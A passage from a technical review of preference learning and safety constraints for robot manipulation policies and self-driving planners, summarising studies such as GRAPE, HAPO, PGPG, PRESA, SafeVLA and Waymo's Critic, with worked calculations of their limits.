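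Xia and colleagues tested this on a real arm that had to fit a square piece onto a stick. They trained the starting policy on 100 demonstrations, then collected 20 attempts with interventions. Each figure in the table comes from 20 trials.

| Training on the interventions | Usual scene | Stick moved | New tablecloth | New stick colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Imitation | 65% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
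| GRAPE's loss | 75% | 40% | 20% | 45% |
| HAPO | 85% | 55% | 30% | 55% |

The rise from 65% to 85% is four extra successes, which is weak evidence on its own. Over all four scenes, the policy trained with HAPO succeeded in 45 of 80 trials, compared with 25 before the training and 36 with GRAPE's loss.

Imitating the interventions did not help, although imitating takeovers improved the driving planner in TakeAD. Xia and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between the original demonstrations and the new data, since plain imitation does not keep the policy from forgetting what it had learned. In simulation, imitating attempts in altered scenes lowered the success rate in the original scenes from 39.3% to 30.7%, while HAPO raised it to 45.3%.

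The ten-action rule is crude. The operator recorded demonstrations at 20 actions per second, so ten actions cover half a second if the robot runs at the same rate. If the gripper began to drift two seconds before the operator stepped in, HAPO would label the first 1.5 seconds of the drift as good.

### Comparing actions the robot never takes

In *NORA-1.5*, Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2025) use predictions to compare different actions from the same moment. Their VLA generates several sequences of five movements for a recorded scene. A world model, a network that predicts how actions change a scene, then predicts the camera image after each sequence. A sequence scores higher if its predicted image is closer to a goal image, which can be the end of the recorded task or the frame five steps later. They add a second score, with half the weight, for closeness to the movements the human made.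 They then use the scores to form pairs and train the VLA on them with DPO.

One score relies on the world model's predictions, which are noisy because the model learned from limited data. The other, closeness to the recorded movements, is more reliable, but it penalises even a good grasp if the human picked up the cup from the other side.

Hung and colleagues tested a real arm on 13 pick-and-place tasks, apparently with ten trials each. Success rose from 56.9% to 70.0% when training used both scores and took the frame five steps later as the goal. It reached 61.5% with the end of the task as the goal, and 57.7% when training used only closeness to the recorded movements. The trained policy also grasped the target in fewer moves. In the ten tasks with other objects on the table, it picked up the wrong object in 12% of trials instead of 16%, but that difference is small enough to be due to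 chance.

When the preference pairs depended only on the predicted distance to the final goal, the robot's success in simulation at moving one object near another, a task that requires avoiding obstacles, fell from 78.7% to 73.9%. Hung and colleagues suggest that a score based only on the goal leaves out the task's implicit safety constraints. The world model's errors over long predictions could also explain the drop, as they note elsewhere. Adding closeness to the human's movements raised success to 88.0%, probably in part because the human had gone around the obstacles.

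### Ranking by progress

Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, estimate how far each attempt has progressed through a successful demonstration. An image network first measures how closely the robot's view at time t matches step j of the demonstration, on a scale from 0 to 1. Progress then depends on reaching the steps in order:

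coverage(t, j) = the larger of coverage(t − 1, j) and coverage(t, j − 1) × match(t, j)

progress(t) = coverage(t, last step but one) × match(t, last step)

For example, a demonstration might have three steps, in which the gripper reaches a cup, holds it and puts it on a shelf. An attempt that matches the steps at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 ends with progress of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65. An attempt that pushes the cup onto the shelf without holding it might match the middle step at only 0.2 and end with progress of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 0.16.

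The method, called PGPG, compares segments of attempts by how much progress increases within them. Comparing them by the sum of their progress values would favour a robot that idles at 0.6 over one that advances from 0.1 to 0.4. In a simulated task of lifting a cube, a policy that started at 44.0% success fell to 32.0% when Luu and colleagues used the sum and rose to 96.7% when they used the increase. If there are several demonstrations, PGPG scores each segment against the one that gives it the largest increase, so an attempt can follow one demonstration at first and another later.

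PGPG discards pairs with similar scores because their labels are often wrong. A higher threshold for the score difference leaves fewer but more accurate labels. Success peaked at a moderate threshold and fell sharply at a very high one, even though the remaining labels were almost perfect.

Luu and colleagues tested PGPG only in simulation. On ten long tasks, they trained a three-billion-parameter VLA on five demonstrations and 20 of its own attempts per task. PGPG raised the success rate from 50.5% to 72.1% over 1,500 test episodes. Imitating the demonstrations and the successful attempts gave 64.8%, even though that method used the simulator's record of which attempts had succeeded. On the hardest task, placing two coffee pots on a stove, none of the 20 attempts had succeeded, and after training with PGPG's rankings of these failures, the robot succeeded only 1.3% of the time.

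The method also assumes that a good attempt moves steadily towards the goal. Luu and colleagues acknowledge that it may misjudge tasks that require going back, for example to put an object down and grip it differently.

### Learning from outcomes instead of comparisons

Much of the feedback robot developers use doesn't compare attempts. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence on people's judgments of whether each attempt succeeded. The robot loses one point per step until it finishes, plus a large penalty if it fails. A value network learns to predict this total from the camera images, so for a successful attempt it estimates the number of steps remaining.

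The change in this estimate shows whether an action helped. Suppose the network expects 1,000 more steps, and 50 steps later it expects 900. The robot has saved 50 steps, so the advantage is +50. If the robot had instead dropped a sleeve of the shirt during those 50 steps and the network then expected 1,200, the advantage would be −250.

Amin and colleagues then train the VLA to imitate all the data, including failures, with a text label on each action that marks its advantage as positive or negative. When the VLA controls the robot after training, it always receives the positive label and produces the kind of action that had that label in the data. Operators intervene in some attempts, and their corrections always get the positive label. Amin and colleagues note that this assumes the corrections are good, and that even experts intervene inconsistently and can't improve subtle qualities such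 as overall speed by intervening.

The training more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour in folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. GRAPE drew its real-robot pairs from only 75 attempts and HAPO used 20, so the results do not show that outcome labels are better than comparisons.

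One safety advantage of success labels is that they can reject both of two bad attempts, whereas a preference label can favour the better one. In the espresso task, an attempt fails if the robot spills the coffee or drops the filter holder. But the reward doesn't penalise anything the success criteria leave out, and it is higher when the robot finishes sooner. The robot is therefore rewarded for knocking against the machine if doing so saves time and spills nothing.

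### Preferences about how to do a task

Sometimes the better of two behaviours depends on what the user wants. A user may want the arm to grasp a mug near the rim or near the base, or to pass an obstacle closely or with plenty of room. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a VLA that has learned to follow such requests still does so after training on a new task.

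Ordinary fine-tuning largely removed this ability to follow preferences. In simulation, a policy trained on tasks with labelled preferences followed requests about where to place an object in 80% of trials on a new task, and requests about grasp height in 88%. After further training on demonstrations of the new task without preference labels, it followed them in 52% and 50% of trials. Each request had two options, so a policy that ignored it would score about 50%. The new demonstrations showed both options with the same instruction, so nothing in them linked the request to the movement.

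Hong and colleagues' method, SPT, generates the missing labels. During the original training, the VLA also learns to identify from a short clip which option the robot chose. A frozen copy of this recogniser then labels the new demonstrations, and the policy trains on them with the label added to each instruction. The recogniser labelled 96.4% of the new demonstrations correctly across five kinds of preference. With these labels, the policy followed 83% of requests about placement and 90% of those about grasp height. When the labels were randomly shuffled, these rates fell back to 50% and 55%.

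On a real arm, Hong and colleagues transferred preferences about obstacle distance from pick-and-place to bowl pushing. They also transferred a preference for a direct or bank shot from air hockey to billiards. The arm followed the request in 21 of 40 trials (52.5%) with ordinary fine-tuning and in 37 (92.5%) with SPT. Task success hardly differed, at 36 and 38 trials respectively.

The method needs demonstrations of both options and a fixed list of preferences. One of those preferences was distance from an obstacle, which matters for safety. After routine fine-tuning, a robot might stop following requests to keep its distance, with no change in its success rate. Even with SPT, the simulated arm followed requests about distance only 75% of the time. Where a minimum distance is essential, developers need to enforce it, for example with the constrained training described in the next section.

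### Evidence on harm

All six studies measure task success, but only some also record things that bear on harm:

| Study | Measures related to harm |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (GRAPE) | How often the robot hits an object |
| Xia and colleagues (HAPO) | None |
| Hung and colleagues (NORA-1.5) | Grasps of the wrong object; avoiding obstacles as a condition of success in one simulated task |
| Luu and colleagues (PGPG) | None |
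| Amin and colleagues (π∗0.6) | Spills and drops, which count as failures when making espresso |
| Hong and colleagues (SPT) | Whether the arm keeps the requested distance from an obstacle |

None of these studies reports contact force or danger to people among its main results. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) define physical safety to cover harm to people, the robot, objects and surroundings. They warn that a robot can still behave unsafely even when it completes its task, and they find limited evidence for methods that try to make the policy itself safer.

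GRAPE's collision rate is the most direct measure in the table, but it counts a light brush and a hard blow equally. GRAPE's efficiency policy took 12% fewer steps on the real robot. If it did so by moving faster over the same path, the arm's average speed rose by 13% and its kinetic energy by 28%, so its collisions may have become harder as well as more frequent.

Other tasks require contact, and the amount of force determines whether an attempt is safe. When something blocks the piece during an insertion, HAPO's robot adjusts its gripper until the piece goes in. The attempt counts as a success even if the arm pressed hard enough to crack the part.

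The tasks in these studies also do not require the arm to respond to a person reaching into its workspace, so a policy could succeed at all of them without learning to stop for a hand. Progress labels would even discourage stopping, because an arm that waits for someone to move makes no progress and is ranked below one that carries on.

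## Keeping safety separate from preference

A comparison provides evidence about crashes only if one of its clips contains a crash. Suppose one driving policy crashes in 1 of 1,000 clips and another in 1 of 10,000. Raters compare 10,000 random pairs, each with one clip from each policy. The expected number of pairs with a crash on one side only is

10,000 × (0.001 × 0.9999 + 0.0001 × 0.999) ≈ 11

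The less safe policy crashes in about ten of these pairs and the safer one in about one. The other 9,989 labels depend on speed, smoothness or whatever else the raters noticed. If the less safe policy is slightly faster and wins 55% of those comparisons, it leads by 999 pairs. The crashes reduce that lead only to 990, so raters would still prefer the policy that crashes ten times as often.

A reward model scores clips instead of whole policies, so it could in principle learn from the 11 pairs that crashes are bad. But 11 pairs cover few kinds of crash, and the model could learn to penalize something else the crashes have in common, such as a busy junction, which would be another case of reward misidentification.

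Real crash rates are far lower. At the Ann Arbor roundabout that Yan and colleagues simulated, about one in 40,000 ten-second trips would end in a crash. If one policy matched that rate and the other crashed a tenth as often, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons between them would contain an average of 0.28 pairs with a crash, and about three in four such datasets would contain none.

If raters label each clip as safe or unsafe, separately from choosing which clip they prefer, a preference for speed cannot cancel the safety label. Raters can also reject both clips in a pair, as they can with a success label for a robot. Safety labels do not make crashes more common, however, so developers still have to produce unsafe clips on purpose.

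### A preference subject to a constraint

In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) have raters compare two short stretches of behaviour by how well each does the task, and separately mark each stretch as safe or unsafe. Their method, PRESA, trains a policy directly on these labels, without a reward model or new rollouts.

PRESA gives each stretch the same kind of score that Tian and Goel gave each rollout, which is higher the more likely the new policy is, compared with the reference policy, to take the recorded actions. If z is the average score of all stretches, PRESA, much like HAPO, treats σ(score − z) as the probability that a stretch is safe and σ(z − score) as the probability that it is unsafe. A stretch that scores 3 above the average, for example, counts as safe with a probability of 95%. Training then solves this problem:

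minimise the average preference loss, subject to: average probability of the correct safety label ≥ δ

The preference loss is close to the DPO loss that GRAPE applies to whole attempts. Gong and colleagues set δ to 0.9 or 0.95, depending on the tasks. To enforce the constraint, they minimise

preference loss + ν × (δ − average probability of the correct safety label)

and adjust the weight ν during training. It rises while the average is below δ and falls once the average is above it. The developer therefore chooses a required level of safety instead of guessing how much task performance a violation is worth.

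A policy can meet this constraint and still favour some dangerous behaviour, because the constraint applies to an average. If the correct label has a probability of 0.96 for 99 stretches and 0 for one unsafe stretch, the average is 0.9504, which satisfies a δ of 0.95.

The constraint also applies to recorded actions, not to what happens when the policy drives. Gong and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the dataset average is close to the average over all stretches from the same source. They conclude that a policy that meets the constraint will remain safe when deployed. This does not follow, because the proof does not cover the new situations that the policy's own actions create.

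### PRESA's tests with computed and human labels

Gong and colleagues first tested PRESA on 38 simulated tasks, with labels computed from the true rewards and costs. Each task has a budget that allows some safety violations. PRESA stayed within it on 31 tasks, including all nine driving tasks. Imitating only the stretches labelled safe stayed within budget on 21 tasks. A version of Safe RLHF, which learns a reward model and a cost model before it trains the policy, did so on at most 12. But PRESA's average cost across the 21 tasks in one of the three test suites was 1.23 times the budget. When Gong and colleagues flipped 30% of the safety labels in a task called BallRun, PRESA's cost rose from 0.09 to 1.49 times the budget.

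They then collected human labels for two driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn, in which the car had to reach its destination quickly without colliding. To vary the driving, they trained policies with different safety costs and also used partly trained versions of them. For each pair of clips, a labeller answered in separate rounds which clip did the task better, whether each was safe, and which was better overall, considering both task performance and safety. They used the last answer as a single general preference to train another policy.

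People who did not know which method had produced each trajectory then judged the results. The table gives task completion relative to PRESA.

| Training labels | Safe, intersection | Safe, U-turn | Task completion, intersection | Task completion, U-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general preference | 80% | 73% | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Separate labels, PRESA | 87% | 83% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separate labels, Safe RLHF | 70% | 55% | 0.92 | 0.82 |

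PRESA did best on both measures, but the evidence is limited. Each method drove ten trajectories in each of three training runs, so PRESA's lead over the general-preference policy seems to be two or three safe trajectories per task. PRESA also received three answers per pair, while the general-preference policy received one, so the extra information may explain some of the improvement. Safe RLHF's result shows that separate labels are not enough if the training method uses them poorly.

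About one in seven of PRESA's 30 test trajectories was still unsafe. Even if all 30 had been safe, a test this small could only have shown, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 10% of such trajectories are unsafe.

### Asking about safety before preference

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single reward model but gives safety labels more weight. The racing car has to cover as much track as possible without driving onto the grass. A person first drives for about five minutes in a learned simulator, making some mistakes on purpose, so the clips contain plenty of unsafe driving without putting a real car at risk.

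For each pair of clips, the person says whether each one is safe. If only one is safe, it wins with a target probability of 1. If both are safe, the person picks the better one, which gets a target of 0.75. If both are unsafe, the target is 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a target of m corresponds to a reward difference of

ln(m / (1 − m))

so an ordinary preference pushes the difference towards 1.1, while a safety label keeps pushing it up without a limit.

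After 500 questions, plain preferences had no clear effect on the share of time the car spent on the grass, compared with simpler good-or-bad labels. The safety questions reduced that share significantly, but the car also covered less track. They raised the average time per pair from 7.1 to 7.9 seconds.

A second person labelled the same pairs and disagreed with the first on about 2% of those with unsafe driving and 23% of those without. This supports asking about safety separately, because the two agreed much more about leaving the road than about style. But the figures exclude pairs that either person skipped, often because they were ambiguous, so real disagreement about safety is probably higher. Kazantzidis and colleagues also found that the car's safety fell sharply once more than 15% of the labels on unsafe pairs were wrong.

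### Safety limits shared by a crowd

Lin and Brown try to avoid separate safety labels altogether. They assume that people want different things from a policy but have the same safety limits:

reward = personal reward + shared penalty

The shared penalty is −K for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. If a trajectory has L steps and the personal reward for each step is between −M and M, a K above 2 × L × M ensures that everyone prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one. With 100 steps and an M of 1, total personal rewards can differ by at most 200, so a penalty of 201 always outweighs the difference. If K were only 50, someone who gained 0.6 points per step from speeding, or 60 in total, would accept an unsafe step.

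A single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons learns the majority's tastes along with the shared safety limit. Lin and Brown therefore use a network that infers from a set of comparisons what kind of user made them, and train a policy, which they call a skill, to suit each kind. For a new task, another policy learns which skill to use at each step. Its reward covers only the task, but every skill it can choose should already avoid unsafe steps.

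They tested this on six simulated tasks, such as reaching a target without entering forbidden areas. A reward of 1 equals the reward of a policy trained with the true safety cost, and a cost of 1 equals the cost of a policy trained on the task alone.

| Training | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus one reward model for all users | 0.82 | 0.05 |
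| Skills learned from the crowd, two versions | 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.03 and 0.02 |
| Task reward plus a reward model from safety-only comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| True safety cost | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The skills avoided nearly all the violations with little loss of task reward. They also performed well when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others. But comparisons about safety alone gave better results on both violations and reward, so the results favour separate safety labels wherever developers can collect them.

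The experiments also don't show that real people have the same safety limits, because a program made all the labels from rewards that included the shared penalty. Two of the ten people in Bıyık and Sadigh's driving study accepted some collisions, which would violate the assumption that everyone shares those limits. When Lin and Brown flipped labels at random, safety got worse but task reward barely changed.

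If people tolerate different amounts of risk, they all agree on rejecting only what exceeds the most permissive person's limit. For example, if nine people accept at most one close pass per trip and a tenth accepts up to five, all ten reject a trip only when it has more than five.

Switching between skills can also exceed a limit on total risk. One skill might make its single close pass early in the trip and another late, so switching from the first to the second halfway through results in two close passes. Lin and Brown suggest using each skill for longer before switching, which is safer but makes the policy less flexible.

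The skills preserve whatever the raters have in common, including anything they all overlook, such as the gap left for cyclists.

### SafeVLA and constrained robot training

In a simulator, a program can count safety violations directly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, use such a cost to train a VLA for mobile robots. They deliberately provoke unsafe behaviour and then apply constrained reinforcement learning, which in its general form solves

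maximise average task reward, subject to: average total cost ≤ limit

*SafeVLA* tests a robot that finds, picks up and fetches objects in simulated homes with hazards such as blind corners, fragile collections and dangerous equipment. The paper reports that its method reduced the safety cost by 83.58% and raised the success rate by 3.85% compared with FLaRe, the best earlier method.

*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests new ways of choosing actions with SafeVLA's trained policies, warns that a low cost can also mean the episode ended before the robot reached its goal. If most violations happen near the object, a robot that gives up halfway will have a low cost without finding a safer path. Giving up more often is unlikely to explain SafeVLA's improvement, because its success rate did not fall.

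Limiting the average cost also allows rare disasters. A robot with a cost of 0 in 99 episodes and 100 in the last one has the same average as a robot with a cost of 1 in every episode. Developers could reduce this problem by limiting the cost of the worst episodes instead, but they would need enough bad episodes to measure that cost.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises methods like SafeVLA for often leaving some violations or making the robot too cautious. It instead trains a network to estimate which situations still allow the robot to stay safe. Training maximises the task reward when the robot is well within these situations and teaches it to recover when it is near their edge. Across five test suites, this reduced the safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. The improvement on both measures suggests that part of SafeVLA's remaining safety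 cost came from its training method and was not necessary to complete the task.

### Waymo's Critic and onboard validation

Constrained training changes which actions a policy tends to choose, but it doesn't block a bad action once the policy is in use. *VLSA* (2025) makes this objection to SafeVLA and adds a layer that enforces explicit limits while the robot acts.

Waymo has a comparable check in its cars. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a driving model that proposes trajectories and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) adds that the layer itself uses AI and checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

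Waymo uses a different system, the Critic, to evaluate driving in simulation and on the road. It looks for dangerous and illegal driving as well as rough turns and uncomfortable braking. When it flags a problem in the driving logs, Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, tests the retrained model in simulation and has the Critic check the fix. Waymo also trains its driving model by reinforcement learning in simulation. The underlying model explicitly identifies objects and the layout of the road, which provides verifiable information for both the Critic and reinforcement learning.

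These checks add less protection if they fail in the same situations as the driving model. Suppose the model proposes a dangerous trajectory in one scene out of 10,000 and the validation layer misses 1% of these trajectories. If the layer's misses are unrelated to what made the trajectory dangerous, a dangerous trajectory gets through in one scene out of a million. But if half the dangerous trajectories result from an object that neither the model nor the layer detects, one gets through in about one scene out of 20,000.

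Waymo says that the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all use the same underlying AI model, which also provides signals for checking trajectories. These components and the trajectory check could therefore share weaknesses, although the car's laser and radar sensors may reduce them. Waymo doesn't publish how often the check rejects a trajectory, how often it is wrong or what the car does after a rejection.

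Waymo reports over ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. That is much stronger evidence of safety than a preference score, but it applies to the whole system, so it does not show how much the validation layer contributes.

### Preference training in deployed vehicles

Little public evidence shows whether any car on the road uses a planner trained on human preferences. Waymo mentions no training on pairwise comparisons in either account. It says feedback from riders and communities helps it find driving to improve, but a complaint that leads engineers to examine a trip is not a preference label. The Critic also assesses comfort, which suggests that human judgements influence the training somewhere, but Waymo does not explain how it trained the Critic to recognise discomfort.

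Waymo has published research on preference training. Vanhoucke's slides from a 2025 talk, *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, present Tian and Goel's method with examples of simulated cars that get too close to a pedestrian before the training and yield afterwards. These cars are part of a traffic model, so the slides do not show that Waymo trains the planner in its own cars this way. Neither does Waymo's expert-rated dataset. Published experiments with other companies' data would not show what runs in customers' cars either.

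### Preferences, constraints and fixed rules

Raters who give a single overall preference can consider the whole situation, so they can approve of a car that crosses a solid line to avoid a child without anyone having written an exception. In Gong and colleagues' test, a policy trained on overall preferences was only slightly less safe than PRESA. But the calculation at the start of this section is a strong reason not to rely on them, because nearly all the labels in ordinary driving would be about something other than crashes. Training on overall preferences also lets other qualities make up for danger, as Waymo's additive rating rubric does, so a taste for aggressive driving can outweigh a risk to people outside the car.

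Labelling safety separately and enforcing it as a constraint prevents much of this trade-off. This approach still needs enough unsafe examples, and a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a scraped kerb from a fatal collision. Someone also has to choose the constraint's limit. PRESA and SafeVLA apply that limit to an average, so meeting it does not show that serious accidents are rare enough.

Fixed rules and independent validation work even when the training data contained no similar case, as long as the sensors detect the danger. However, a rule that is right nearly all the time can force a crash. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, and the next lane is empty but lies across a solid line. Even if the car brakes immediately at 8 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. A check that rejects every trajectory across the line also rejects the swerve that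 would avoid the collision.

Kazantzidis and colleagues' racing car had a milder version of this problem. Because safety had priority over progress, the car stayed on the road even if it had to stop at a very sharp turn, and stopping could be dangerous in traffic.

Engineers can rank the rules to allow sensible exceptions. If avoiding a collision ranks above staying in lane, the car may cross the line when every trajectory within the lane leads to a crash. Kazantzidis and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added potholes and other cars to the track and let people name the most serious danger in each pair. When driving on grass counted slightly less than the other dangers, the car left the road more often but hit no other cars and very few potholes. When potholes and other cars counted slightly less, it almost never left the road but hit both more often.

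Strict checks can also interrupt safe driving. If a car makes ten plans a second and the check wrongly rejects one in 10,000, the check intervenes without cause about every 17 minutes. Sudden braking each time would annoy passengers and endanger people in the vehicles behind, so developers need to measure false alarms as well as missed dangers.

Fixed checks work best for serious harms that a program can detect reliably, above all collisions, with lane and comfort rules ranked below them. Safety labels are more useful for dangers that are hard to define, such as forcing another driver to brake by pushing into a gap. The planner can then use preferences to choose among the remaining trajectories. If every available trajectory leads to a collision, the planner still needs a rule for choosing one, such as picking the one with the lowest impact speed. Engineers have to set that rule in advance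 because ordinary comparisons contain too few such cases for a policy to learn it.
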